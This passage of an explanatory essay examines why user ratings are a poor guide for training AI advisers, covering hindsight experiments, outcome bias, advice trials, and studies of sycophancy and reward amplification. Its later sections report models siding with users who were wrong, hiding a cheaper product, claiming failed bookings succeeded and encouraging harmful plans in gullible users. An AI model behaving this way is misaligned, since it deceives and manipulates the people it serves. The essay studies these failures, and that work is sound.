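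The researchers then tested two chatbots with people, this time using Llama-3-8B. They recruited 200 participants in the United States and used ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used the one trained on partial hindsight. Participants read their requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is the share who returned it.

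| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The honest chatbot's immediate ratings were 0.05 stars lower than the other's, a gap well within what chance would produce with 100 people using each. Once buyers knew what they had bought, the honest chatbot led by more than a star. Honesty hardly lowered its ratings, since people liked it about as much as the other chatbot at first and liked it just as much after they knew the outcome.

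Among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to get higher true utility from their purchases. Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship among people who used the other chatbot. This fits the formulas, because a rating based on the user's expectations can reflect the result only if the assistant leaves those expectations roughly accurate.

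The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism can occur, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is in real products. The chatbots were small models, far less capable than the assistants people use now, and their training feedback came from another model. Liang and colleagues checked that model against people in ten scenarios, and its choice of shop matched that of most participants every time. However, ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%.

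The task was also artificial. Participants were paid $1.10 for about five minutes' work and did not receive a television. The researchers assigned their requirement, prepared the chatbot's replies in advance, and told buyers the truth at the end. Most people who ask for advice have several aims that they can only partly put into words, and nobody tells them afterwards whether the advice met those aims.

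### What a simulation has to know

Liang and colleagues simulated the results of the advice because letting people suffer the consequences of bad advice just to collect their ratings would be costly and sometimes unethical. Simulations can also show rare events on demand. A developer could show every householder a simulated flood, and the insurer's reply to the claim, within seconds of the AI's answer.

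Such a simulation does not have to be perfect. The world model does not use the conversation, so the assistant cannot exploit its mistakes by telling the user something more hopeful. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the small chatbot model itself in one test, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. With immediate ratings, it was −0.71.

But a world model that can't be flattered can still lack the facts. Return to the 1,000 householders and to assistants A, which always says "yes", and B, which reads each policy. Suppose the world model knows that 70% of policies cover floods but has not seen any of them. It will simulate an insurer that pays in 70% of cases, whatever the householder's own policy says. If raters give five stars to an answer that the simulation confirms and one star to an answer that it contradicts, then

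rating of "yes" = 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8

rating of "no" = 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2

Assistant A averages 3.8. Assistant B, which says "yes" to 700 people and "no" to 300, averages 0.7 × 3.8 + 0.3 × 2.2 = 3.32. B would therefore get a lower rating in the simulation even though its answers are right. If the world model had the policies, A would still average 3.8, but B would average 5.0. In the shop, one list of products contained all the relevant facts, whereas the facts needed for personal advice are often in private papers or known only to another person.

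Using recorded real outcomes avoids this difficulty. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a way to train models to make predictions about events that have already happened. The model receives only information from before a certain date, and its reward depends on what happened afterwards. Because the outcomes are already known, nobody has to wait for them or simulate them. This suits questions with recorded answers, but there is no record of whether an insurer would have paid for a flood that did not occur.

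### When the facts never come out

Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings get closer to the truth as raters see more of the future. Suppose that rewards lie between r_min and r_max at each step, and a rater sees N steps of results. When the rater compares two assistants, the results still to come can change the difference in utility by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

For example, suppose each step is a month, γ is 0.9, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total discounted reward is at most 10. After a year, rewards not yet seen can still change the comparison by up to 2.5, but after three years they can change it by at most 0.2.

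The proof assumes that raters can judge the results that have already occurred. The false answer about flood insurance may have no visible result for decades. If 1% of homes flood each year, about 50 of the 1,000 will have flooded after five years. About 15 of those will belong to the 300 people whom assistant A misinformed. Suppose that these 15 change their rating from 4.6 to 1, and everyone else's rating stays the same. A's new average is

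(985 × 4.6 + 15 × 1) / 1,000 = 4.55

Assistant B averaged 4.12, so Assistant A is still clearly ahead after five years. At that point, 285 people do not know that they are uninsured.

This calculation slightly favors A because it ignores what other users learn from a flood. A's other 35 flooded users find that the insurer pays, and might raise their rating to 5. All 50 of B's flooded users find that their answer was right, including the 15 who disliked hearing "no". If all 85 give five stars, A's average becomes 4.56 and B's 4.16. On these assumptions, B's average overtakes A's only when about 29% of homes have flooded, which takes 34 years at 1% a year.

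A developer would get much more accurate averages by looking only at users whose homes had flooded. Among those 50, A averages (35 × 5 + 15 × 1) / 50 = 3.8 and B averages 5.0, which are the true values. But the developer would have to identify these users and persuade them to reply. The method also works only because flooding doesn't depend on what the assistant said. People who discover that advice about a symptom was wrong are often those who doubted it enough to see a doctor, and their experience may not be typical of everyone who received it.

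Some facts never come out, as with the needless car repair and other credence goods. When the user could look a fact up, doing so is sometimes better than waiting. If the developer asked householders to read their policy's exclusions before rating the answer again, ten minutes of reading could reveal all 300 mistakes, compared with 15 after five years of waiting.

### Good advice that ends badly

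Users who do learn the result may give it too much weight. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by how good it was at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five studies in which undergraduates read about other people's medical decisions and gambles for money, along with their outcomes.

In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to operate. The operation succeeded in one version of the case, and the man died in another. The decision looks sound in both versions because, if survivors live to 70, the operation offers an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 years in pain without it.

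The students knew they had all the relevant information that the person deciding had, so the outcome could not tell them more about the quality of the decision. They still tended to rate a decision higher when it had turned out well. In the first study, nearly half rated the same decision as better when the outcome was good, although they saw both versions and could have noticed that only the outcome differed. That study had just 20 participants, but in 2023 Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and again found that outcomes affected the ratings (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*).

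Users of an AI assistant have more reason to judge advice by its results than those students did. They usually don't know what the assistant knew or how carefully it weighed the risks, so a bad result is some evidence of bad advice. Suppose half of all advice is good and works 90% of the time, and the other half is bad and works 50% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the advice was bad rises from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83%. A user who gives a low rating after a failure will usually be right, but one time in six the advice will have been good.

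Luck played little part in the shopping experiment, because the chatbot could read the list to see whether a television had 8K resolution. Luck matters more in decisions about an operation, an investment or a change of job, so even the best available advice will turn out badly for some of the people who follow it.

Averaging the ratings removes some of this unfairness. If two assistants advise many similar patients, luck will be spread fairly evenly between them, and the assistant that gives better advice should have more patients who do well. But a five-star scale can still rank assistants in the wrong order when results differ greatly in size. In the earlier example, flood cover costs $500 a year for a house with a 1% chance each year of $100,000 in damage. Suppose one assistant tells 100 such householders not to buy cover and another tells 100 to buy it. Everyone follows the advice, and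 one house in each group floods.

| | Told not to buy | Told to buy |
|---|---|---|
| The 99 without a flood | Saved $500, give 5 stars | Paid $500 for nothing, give 4 stars |
| The one with a flood | Lost $100,000, gives 1 star | Insurer pays, gives 5 stars |
| Average rating | 4.96 | 4.01 |
| Total cost to the group | $100,000 | $50,000 |

The advice not to buy costs twice as much but gets almost one more star. The householder who lost $100,000 can take off only four stars, so the 99 who saved $500 each outweigh that loss in the average rating. The ratings are misleading even though every user knows exactly what happened and rated it honestly.

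### What would have happened otherwise

Even a user who knows the result and makes fair allowance for luck has seen only one course of events. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report from their shopping task, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers at $950 and $770 both had them, but the chatbot trained on partial hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and would find that it had adjustable racks, but would not learn from this that they had overpaid by $180. The researchers acknowledge that partial hindsight may encourage a chatbot to conceal information about products the customer did not buy.

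A user who follows advice about sleep or a quarrel can't look up how they would have felt without it, whereas a shopper can at least look up the dishwasher they didn't buy. The closest substitute is a group of similar people who didn't receive the advice, which researchers can create by assigning people at random. Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, did this in a trial with 2,302 people.

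Participants chose to focus on health, careers or relationships. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups for a conversation with GPT-4o. In eight groups, people discussed a problem in the area they had chosen. These groups differed in whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific, practical suggestions, and whether they included the participant's personal details. People in the ninth group, the control, talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to answer more questions.

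Most people reported following the chatbot's advice, including 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem and 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. The first figure rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when the chatbot had the participant's personal details. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with minor ones. Their ratings on the day only partly predicted whether they would follow the advice. Those who said they intended to follow it, or found it surprising, were more likely to do so. After the researchers controlled for these ratings, how valuable people had found the advice for themselves did not help predict whether they followed it.

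At the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Among people who had discussed a personal problem, those who reported following the advice gave answers 1.00 point higher on a five-point scale than those who did not. The gap was nearly the same, at 0.98 points, among people who had talked about their hobbies, so whatever produced it was not specific to advice about personal problems. Without the hobby group for comparison, a developer might conclude from the gap that the advice had worked.

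There are several possible reasons for the gap. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Doing almost anything a chatbot suggests, such as trying a new recipe, might lift people's mood. The question itself may also explain part of the gap, since someone who followed no advice has little reason to agree that the advice they followed helped.

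The researchers also combined answers about mood, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later, the researchers detected no difference between the two groups. People who followed advice had improved more than people who didn't, but this was true in the hobby group as well.

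The comparison also helps avoid blaming the chatbot unfairly. In each group, about 6% to 8% of participants developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above the threshold for clinical concern. Someone who became depressed after discussing their marriage with an AI could easily blame the conversation. But the rate was much the same among people who had talked about gardening or football, so the advice does not appear to have raised it overall, though it may have harmed some people and helped others.

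This result is based on only one conversation per person and on participants' own reports of whether they followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues also used a second model to flag potentially harmful answers, which GPT-4o replaced before participants saw them. Without this filter, 22 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful answer. The trial therefore does not show that unfiltered advice is safe, or what happens to people who consult a chatbot every day or in a crisis.

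The well-being score was also an imprecise measure of whether the advice worked. Someone who asked how to improve a job application might get an interview because of the advice and feel no different overall, and two to three weeks is a short time in a career. The control group received advice too, about hobbies, and most of them followed it. The trial therefore shows that discussing a problem with GPT-4o did no more for general well-being than chatting to it about a hobby, but not whether either is better than no conversation at all.

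Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app in which a chatbot called Sunnie asks users how they feel and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to use the app for six weeks, ideally on at least two days a week, or to go without it on a waiting list. The students completed surveys at the start and every two weeks.

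By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also did slightly better over time on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing. Cachia and colleagues found no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or students' confidence in their academic ability.

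The students could not have worked out these effects from their own experience. Loneliness fell in both groups during the term, probably because students were making friends, and fell somewhat faster among those with the app. A student who felt less lonely might have credited the app with the whole improvement. Mindfulness fell in the waiting-list group but stayed level among app users. A student whose mindfulness had not changed might have concluded that the app did nothing, when it may have prevented a decline. In written comments after the six weeks, 58% of the app's users mentioned improvements in overall well-being. These comments give a much more favourable picture of the app than the small differences between the groups do.

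There are reasons to be cautious about those differences. If the app had no effect, chance would still produce a trend at least as strong as each of the six favourable ones about 2% to 4% of the time. The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, and none of the six trends would remain statistically significant after the strictest common correction for testing that many. All the results come from students' own reports, and only about two thirds of the students completed all four surveys. Two of the six researchers, including the one who led the study, are employees and directors of the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts of interest. The team also registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data, which makes selective reporting easier to detect.

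The two trials can both be right, because they compare chatbots with different things. Students on the waiting list knew they had not received the app. If app users felt better merely because they had received something meant to help, or because they had a friendly chatbot to talk to, that would count as a benefit of Flourish. In the British trial, the control group also had a friendly chatbot, so any such benefit would have appeared in both groups and cancelled out.

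## When the advice changes the person who rates it

Having users wait for results before they rate advice makes the rating more reliable only if they still judge by the standards they had when they asked. A shopper who wanted an 8K television but bought the wrong set on a chatbot's advice still wants an 8K television, and so gives the chatbot a low rating. Advice about a quarrel, a career or a marriage can change the user's idea of a good result. The user then rates the advice by the new standard, and learning more facts will not necessarily correct the rating.

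### How the rating moves

Suppose Tom skips his sister's graduation to go away with friends, and she is hurt. He asks an assistant whether he should apologise, and it tells him he was right to put himself first. The answer may change his beliefs about the facts, for example by persuading him that his sister is exaggerating. It may make him confident of an opinion he held tentatively. Or it may change his standards, so that he no longer thinks a brother should turn up or say sorry, and instead thinks relatives owe each other only what they have promised.

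The householder in the flood example wanted a true answer throughout, so reading the policy would be enough to change their rating. But if Tom's standards have changed, he can know everything that happened, including that his sister has stopped calling him, and still give five stars.

The earlier formula for a rating weighted the value of the advice, U(s), by the user's beliefs, B(s | o). If the conversation changes the user's standards from U to U′, the formula becomes

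rating = Σ B(s | o) × U′(s)

A user who knows all the facts gives the rating U′(s). By their original standards they would have given U(s), so the two ratings differ by U′(s) − U(s). If Tom would once have given the answer two stars and now gives it five, the difference is three stars, and learning more about the quarrel would not remove it.

Advice can distort a comparison of ratings by changing how confident users are that it is right, even if their standards stay fixed. Suppose Tom is undecided about who was at fault, and gives five stars to an answer he thinks is right and two to one he thinks is wrong. An assistant that takes his side makes him 80% sure that it is right, so he rates it 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. An equally persuasive assistant that told him to apologise would also get 4.4, so the ratings would not show which was right. If he finds blame harder to accept, and the critical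 assistant makes him only 60% sure that it is right, he gives it a lower rating of 3.8.

Advice can change the user who rates it, including the standards they use to judge it. Random assignment does not solve this. In an A/B test, the two groups of users are alike before their conversations, but the versions they used may have made them different by the time they give their ratings.

Changing someone's standards can help them. A person who learns from an adviser that a partner's constant insults are not normal will judge the advice by a new and probably better standard. The rating alone doesn't show whether the person's standards have improved or deteriorated.

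### How often assistants take the user's side

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Earlier researchers mostly measured agreement with false claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often assistants endorse what users have done. An assistant can endorse a user's actions while contradicting the user's words, for example by telling someone who thinks they did wrong that they did what was right for them.

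The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, between March and August 2025. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

Redditors had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins. A Redditor explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up commendable. On the statements about harmful actions, the models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a clear stance.

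Cheng and colleagues write in their summary that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The figure is a difference in percentage points, but it is easy to mistake for a relative increase. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a model was "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's view. For general advice, according to a table in the preprint of the same title as the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so between 77% and 94% of the time. The models averaged 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. A relative increase of 49% would have put their average at only 58%.

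Stanford (2026), where most of the researchers work, says the 49% covers general advice and the Reddit posts together, which fits gaps of 48 and 51 points. Nobody could calculate a relative increase for the Reddit posts, because the researchers chose only posts that people had condemned, so the human rate is zero.

The rates for general advice leave out replies that took no clear side, which made up 57% to 86% of the models' replies, depending on the model, and 68% of the human answers. If we count every reply in the preprint's table, the models explicitly endorsed the user's action about 25% of the time, and people did so about 12% of the time. The gap was larger for explicit objections, which appeared in 19% of people's answers and about 3% of the models' replies.

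### What agreement does to the user

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a quarrel. In one scenario, a man tells relatives about his wife's early pregnancy at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply saying that he was either in the right or in the wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel and answered questions on scales that ran up to 7.

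In the remaining experiment, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified, and told both to be polite and empathic. The table shows how many points agreement added or subtracted, compared with disagreement.

| Measure | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Real quarrel |
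|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the real quarrels, people who talked to the agreeing chatbot felt about 25% more in the right than those who talked to the disagreeing one. They were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to improve the situation, or changing their own behaviour, and 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot. Of the messages participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault when the chatbot had disagreed with the writer, compared with 50% when it had agreed.

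Agreement often comes with warmth, so participants might have been responding to kindness rather than to being told they were right. To check this, Cheng and colleagues wrote both the agreeing and the disagreeing replies in two tones, one neutral and machine-like and the other like that of a close friend. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The preprint's estimates suggest that a friendly tone changed the 2.07-point effect on feeling in the right by no more than about half a point in either direction. Making an assistant less friendly would therefore probably not prevent the effect.

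Tone did affect what people thought of the adviser. Agreement raised their trust in its integrity when the tone was neutral, but hardly at all when the tone was friendly.

The researchers also told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. People rated the reply more highly when they thought a person had written it, but agreement swayed their judgment about as much under either label. A low opinion of an adviser therefore did not protect them from its influence. Users also did not seem to notice that the chatbot was biased in their favour. In written comments after the real quarrels, 7% of those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had talked to the disagreeing one.

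The experiments had no neutral group, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from agreement making people surer of themselves and how much from disagreement making them doubt themselves. This matters most for the real quarrels, which the researchers deliberately kept ambiguous, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. The disagreeing chatbot had instructions to find fault with every user. Some users had probably done little wrong, and it would have been fair for them to give the chatbot a low rating.

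The experiments also don't show that people gave higher ratings because their judgment had changed. They may have just enjoyed hearing that they were right. The difference affects whether a developer can get better ratings by asking people if the advice was sound. Someone who only enjoyed the agreement might still give a useful answer, but someone whom the advice had persuaded would say that it was sound.

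Participants reported their intentions immediately after reading one reply or having one conversation, so the study does not show how many later apologised or how long the effect lasted.

### Flagged conversations and their ratings

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar influence in real use. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week on Claude.ai in December 2025. On their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which they divided into three kinds:

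- Reality distortion potential: the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example if the assistant confirms that colleagues are conspiring against them.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, for example by repeatedly asking whether they or their partner is in the wrong.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for example by sending romantic messages that the assistant has written.

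Claude Opus 4.5 graded each kind as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose test on a four-level scale. Reality distortion potential was the kind most often graded severe, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were graded severe less often, but each in more than one conversation in 10,000.

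The rates were much higher for personal advice. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% on health and less than 1% on software. In conversations with reality distortion potential, the assistant agreed with users' existing beliefs more often than it made up facts. These beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling, which neither the user nor the assistant could check.

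All these frequencies come from general traffic. Sharma and colleagues studied how users rated flagged conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, all of which users had given a thumbs up or down. Flagged conversations became more common in this sample over the year, but the researchers could not tell whether the assistant had changed or different people had begun leaving ratings. The sample cannot be used to estimate how common flagged conversations are among users in general.

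For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations as a whole, and this held across subjects. The share was still above average when the transcript contained signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, but it was substantially below average when there were signs that the user had judged or acted against their own values.

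People generally can't see that their own beliefs are false, but they may recognise that a message they sent did not sound like them. However, the difference in ratings comes partly from how the researchers identified cases where people acted against their values. The signs often included expressions of regret, and a user who has just expressed regret is unlikely to give a thumbs up.

The high ratings may also have other causes. Many of the flagged conversations ran to dozens of exchanges, and people who dislike an assistant's answers may leave sooner. The data also do not show how the same users would have rated an assistant that challenged them.

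The evidence on regret comes mainly from the general traffic. About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) showed signs that users had acted against their own values, and about 720 (0.048%) showed signs that they had adopted a false belief. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners, former partners or relatives, and then wrote that they regretted it. Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

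These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. They did not follow users across conversations, so the study can't show how many people gave a thumbs up and changed their minds weeks later.

### Users who want comfort or a decision

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Someone whose partner has just left may want comfort now and criticism later, if at all. Someone who struggles to write an awkward message may be glad to have Claude draft it, as they might have asked a friend to do. The researchers do not regard deference, or even the loss of a skill, as harmful in itself. A person who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where they want. If users know what they are getting and want it, a thumbs up correctly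 shows that the advice served them.

The researchers' standards are also open to dispute. The Redditors are one online community with largely American norms, although Cheng and colleagues got similar results with judgments from paid online workers. In one of the imagined quarrels, a wealthy woman gives her cousin's teenage daughter the same expensive ring and handbag that she gives her own daughter, which upsets the girl's mother, who had spent less. Redditors blamed the woman, but plenty of people would not. Willingness to apologise is not always a virtue either, for example in someone whose family blames them for everything.

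Sharma and colleagues give their highest grade for value judgments to an assistant that offers several perspectives and helps users clarify their own values. Some users who ask a direct question would find this evasive and could reasonably prefer a verdict. Overruling their thumbs up for a verdict would replace their idea of good advice with the researchers', and Mill's warning about outsiders would apply.

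These objections affect what we should call a distortion, but not the finding that advice changes the rater. That finding doesn't depend on whether the Redditors were right, because Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random, and people who received different replies judged the same conduct differently.

### Telling endorsed deference from induced deference

Deference is endorsed if a person wants it for their own reasons and would still want it if they knew how the adviser worked. It is induced if the adviser's influence produced the wish to defer. A person can give a thumbs up in either case, so distinguishing the two requires other evidence.

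A developer could gather one kind of evidence by asking users, before the conversation begins, whether they want comfort, a decision or criticism, and later asking them to rate the advice against that answer. Tom might have written that he wanted to understand how his sister saw things. In the real-quarrel experiment, fewer than 10% of the agreeing chatbot's replies raised the other person's perspective. If Tom reread his request, he might notice that the assistant had not met it, even if he felt satisfied.

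Developers could also tell users that the adviser is biased and ask them to rate it again. Cheng and colleagues told participants at the end that the researchers had assigned the chatbot its stance. Someone who wanted comfort would have little reason to lower their rating after learning this, but someone who thought the opinion was impartial would. Telling people only that the adviser is an AI would not be an adequate test, since that label did not reduce its influence.

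A longer experiment could measure how much of the wish to defer comes from using the assistant. Suppose 20% of users initially want an assistant to make decisions for them. The developer randomly gives half of all users a version that makes decisions and the other half a version that helps them decide for themselves. If, after a month, 60% of the first group want an assistant to make their decisions, compared with 20% of the second group, using the first version has raised the share by 40 percentage points.

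This would not prove that the wish was unreasonable, because people might have learned that the assistant decided well. The developer could test this explanation by asking questions with known answers and making the assistant less reliable on some subjects than on others. People who defer because the advice is good should defer less on the subjects where it is often wrong, if they can find out about the errors. If they defer just as much after seeing the errors, habit or misplaced trust is a better explanation.

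Asking people again after several weeks away from the assistant would show whether the wish lasts, but the assistant may have induced even a lasting wish. Most of the Claude users who adopted false beliefs showed no sign of giving them up. A stronger test would also have people hear the best case against what the assistant told them, from someone it had not influenced.

The hardest cases are those where advice has improved a person's standards. Suppose someone comes to see, over many conversations with an assistant, that their partner is abusing them. They now rate the advice to leave highly, though by their original standards they would have given it a low rating. A test based on what they wanted beforehand would count the change against the assistant, while one based on what they think now would count it in the assistant's favour. There is good reason to trust the new standard if friends,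 a counsellor and other people who know the couple reach the same view independently, but much less if only the assistant supports it and has heard only one side.

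## What happens when models are trained or chosen on ratings

When an assistant changes a user's standards, that user's rating becomes misleading. If a developer trains the next model on that rating, the effect spreads to everyone who uses the model. The same happens when a rating is too high because the user could not see a fact or did not yet know how the advice turned out.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. When a developer uses ratings only to measure an assistant, overrated answers distort the average in proportion to how common they are. But optimising for ratings means looking for the highest-rated answers. An answer can get a high rating because it is good or because it is overrated, and in a large search a few badly overrated answers can displace the others among the highest rated.

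### Picking the best-rated answer

Suppose a model writes n drafts of a reply and the developer shows the user whichever draft would get the highest rating. Of all the drafts the model writes, 70% are weak, 29% are sound, and 1% are reassuring but false. Users rate weak drafts 2 and sound drafts 4, which is what they are worth. They rate the false drafts 5, although these are worth only 1.

The developer shows a false draft whenever there is at least one among the n, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^n. The user gets a weak draft only if all n are weak, which has a probability of 0.7^n. In the remaining cases the user gets a sound one. Only the false drafts have an error in their rating, and it is 4 stars, so

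average error = 4 × (1 − 0.99^n)

| Drafts (n) | Average rating of the chosen draft | Average worth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.61 | 2.57 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 4.04 | 3.66 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 4.63 | 2.10 | 2.54 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

These ratings measure the drafts extremely well. The average rating is off by 0.04 stars, and the correlation between a draft's rating and its worth is 0.91, far higher than in any of the studies of real ratings described earlier. Choosing among a few drafts by rating also works well, and the user does best with nine drafts. Beyond nine, each extra draft raises the chosen draft's rating but lowers its worth. With 1,000 drafts, the user nearly always gets a false answer and gives it five stars.

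The damage in the table comes from a kind of answer that is consistently overrated. Random errors do less harm. If errors are unrelated to worth and vary as much as worth does, with both following a bell curve, the best-rated draft is still overrated. But on average half of its apparent advantage is real, however many drafts there are, so comparing more drafts still helps.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general rule for this kind of selection. Let g be 1 if a draft agrees with a user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the share of all drafts that score no higher than this one. If no two drafts tie, choosing the best of N changes the rate of agreement by

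N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together. When N is large, U^(N−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring drafts. What matters is therefore how common agreement is among those drafts, not how raters feel about agreement on average. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar result for RLHF, in which stronger training gives more weight to high-scoring answers. They also find a case where the problem disappears. If a model almost never agrees with a particular mistake to begin with, there is almost nothing for the selection to amplify.

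Researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. Because the reward models usually rated corrections above agreement, a developer who looked only at the overall average could miss the large minority of questions where agreement scored higher.

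Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy would be worse if the person who wrote the prompt also judged the answer, because that person is more likely than a separate annotator to share any misconception in the prompt. They did not test this conjecture, which applies directly to user ratings.

The paper also derives a penalty for agreeing with users who are wrong, which is the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. For general knowledge, a developer could apply the penalty using prepared questions with known answers. To apply it to the flood question, the developer would first have to know which householders were wrong about their policies.

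### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of what training on user ratings can do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each of several rounds, simulated users talked to the current version of the model and gave a thumbs up to conversations they especially liked and a thumbs down to those they especially disliked. The researchers then trained the model to give more answers like those in the liked conversations and fewer like those in the disliked ones before the next round.

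The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits ratings because it needs only a judgment of each answer, while ordinary RLHF needs comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The researchers ran the training loop in four settings, with other language models playing the users.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as return to drugs | Encourage it |
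| Booking | Asks for a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion in the question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. The booking setting most resembles the flood question. Users could read the assistant's messages but not the error from the booking tool. They tended to give a thumbs down when the assistant mentioned the error and a thumbs up when it told them they had a ticket, so the model learned to confirm bookings it had not made. This is the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues' theory predicts. In other conversations, the trained model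 asked users whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this implausible for therapy talk, because many people would prefer a hard truth to encouragement, so they divided the users into two groups. One group rewarded encouragement and had background notes describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other group rewarded good advice and had notes describing them as independent. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else suitable advice. It still did so when the notes did not mention gullibility, as long as something else in them distinguished the two groups.

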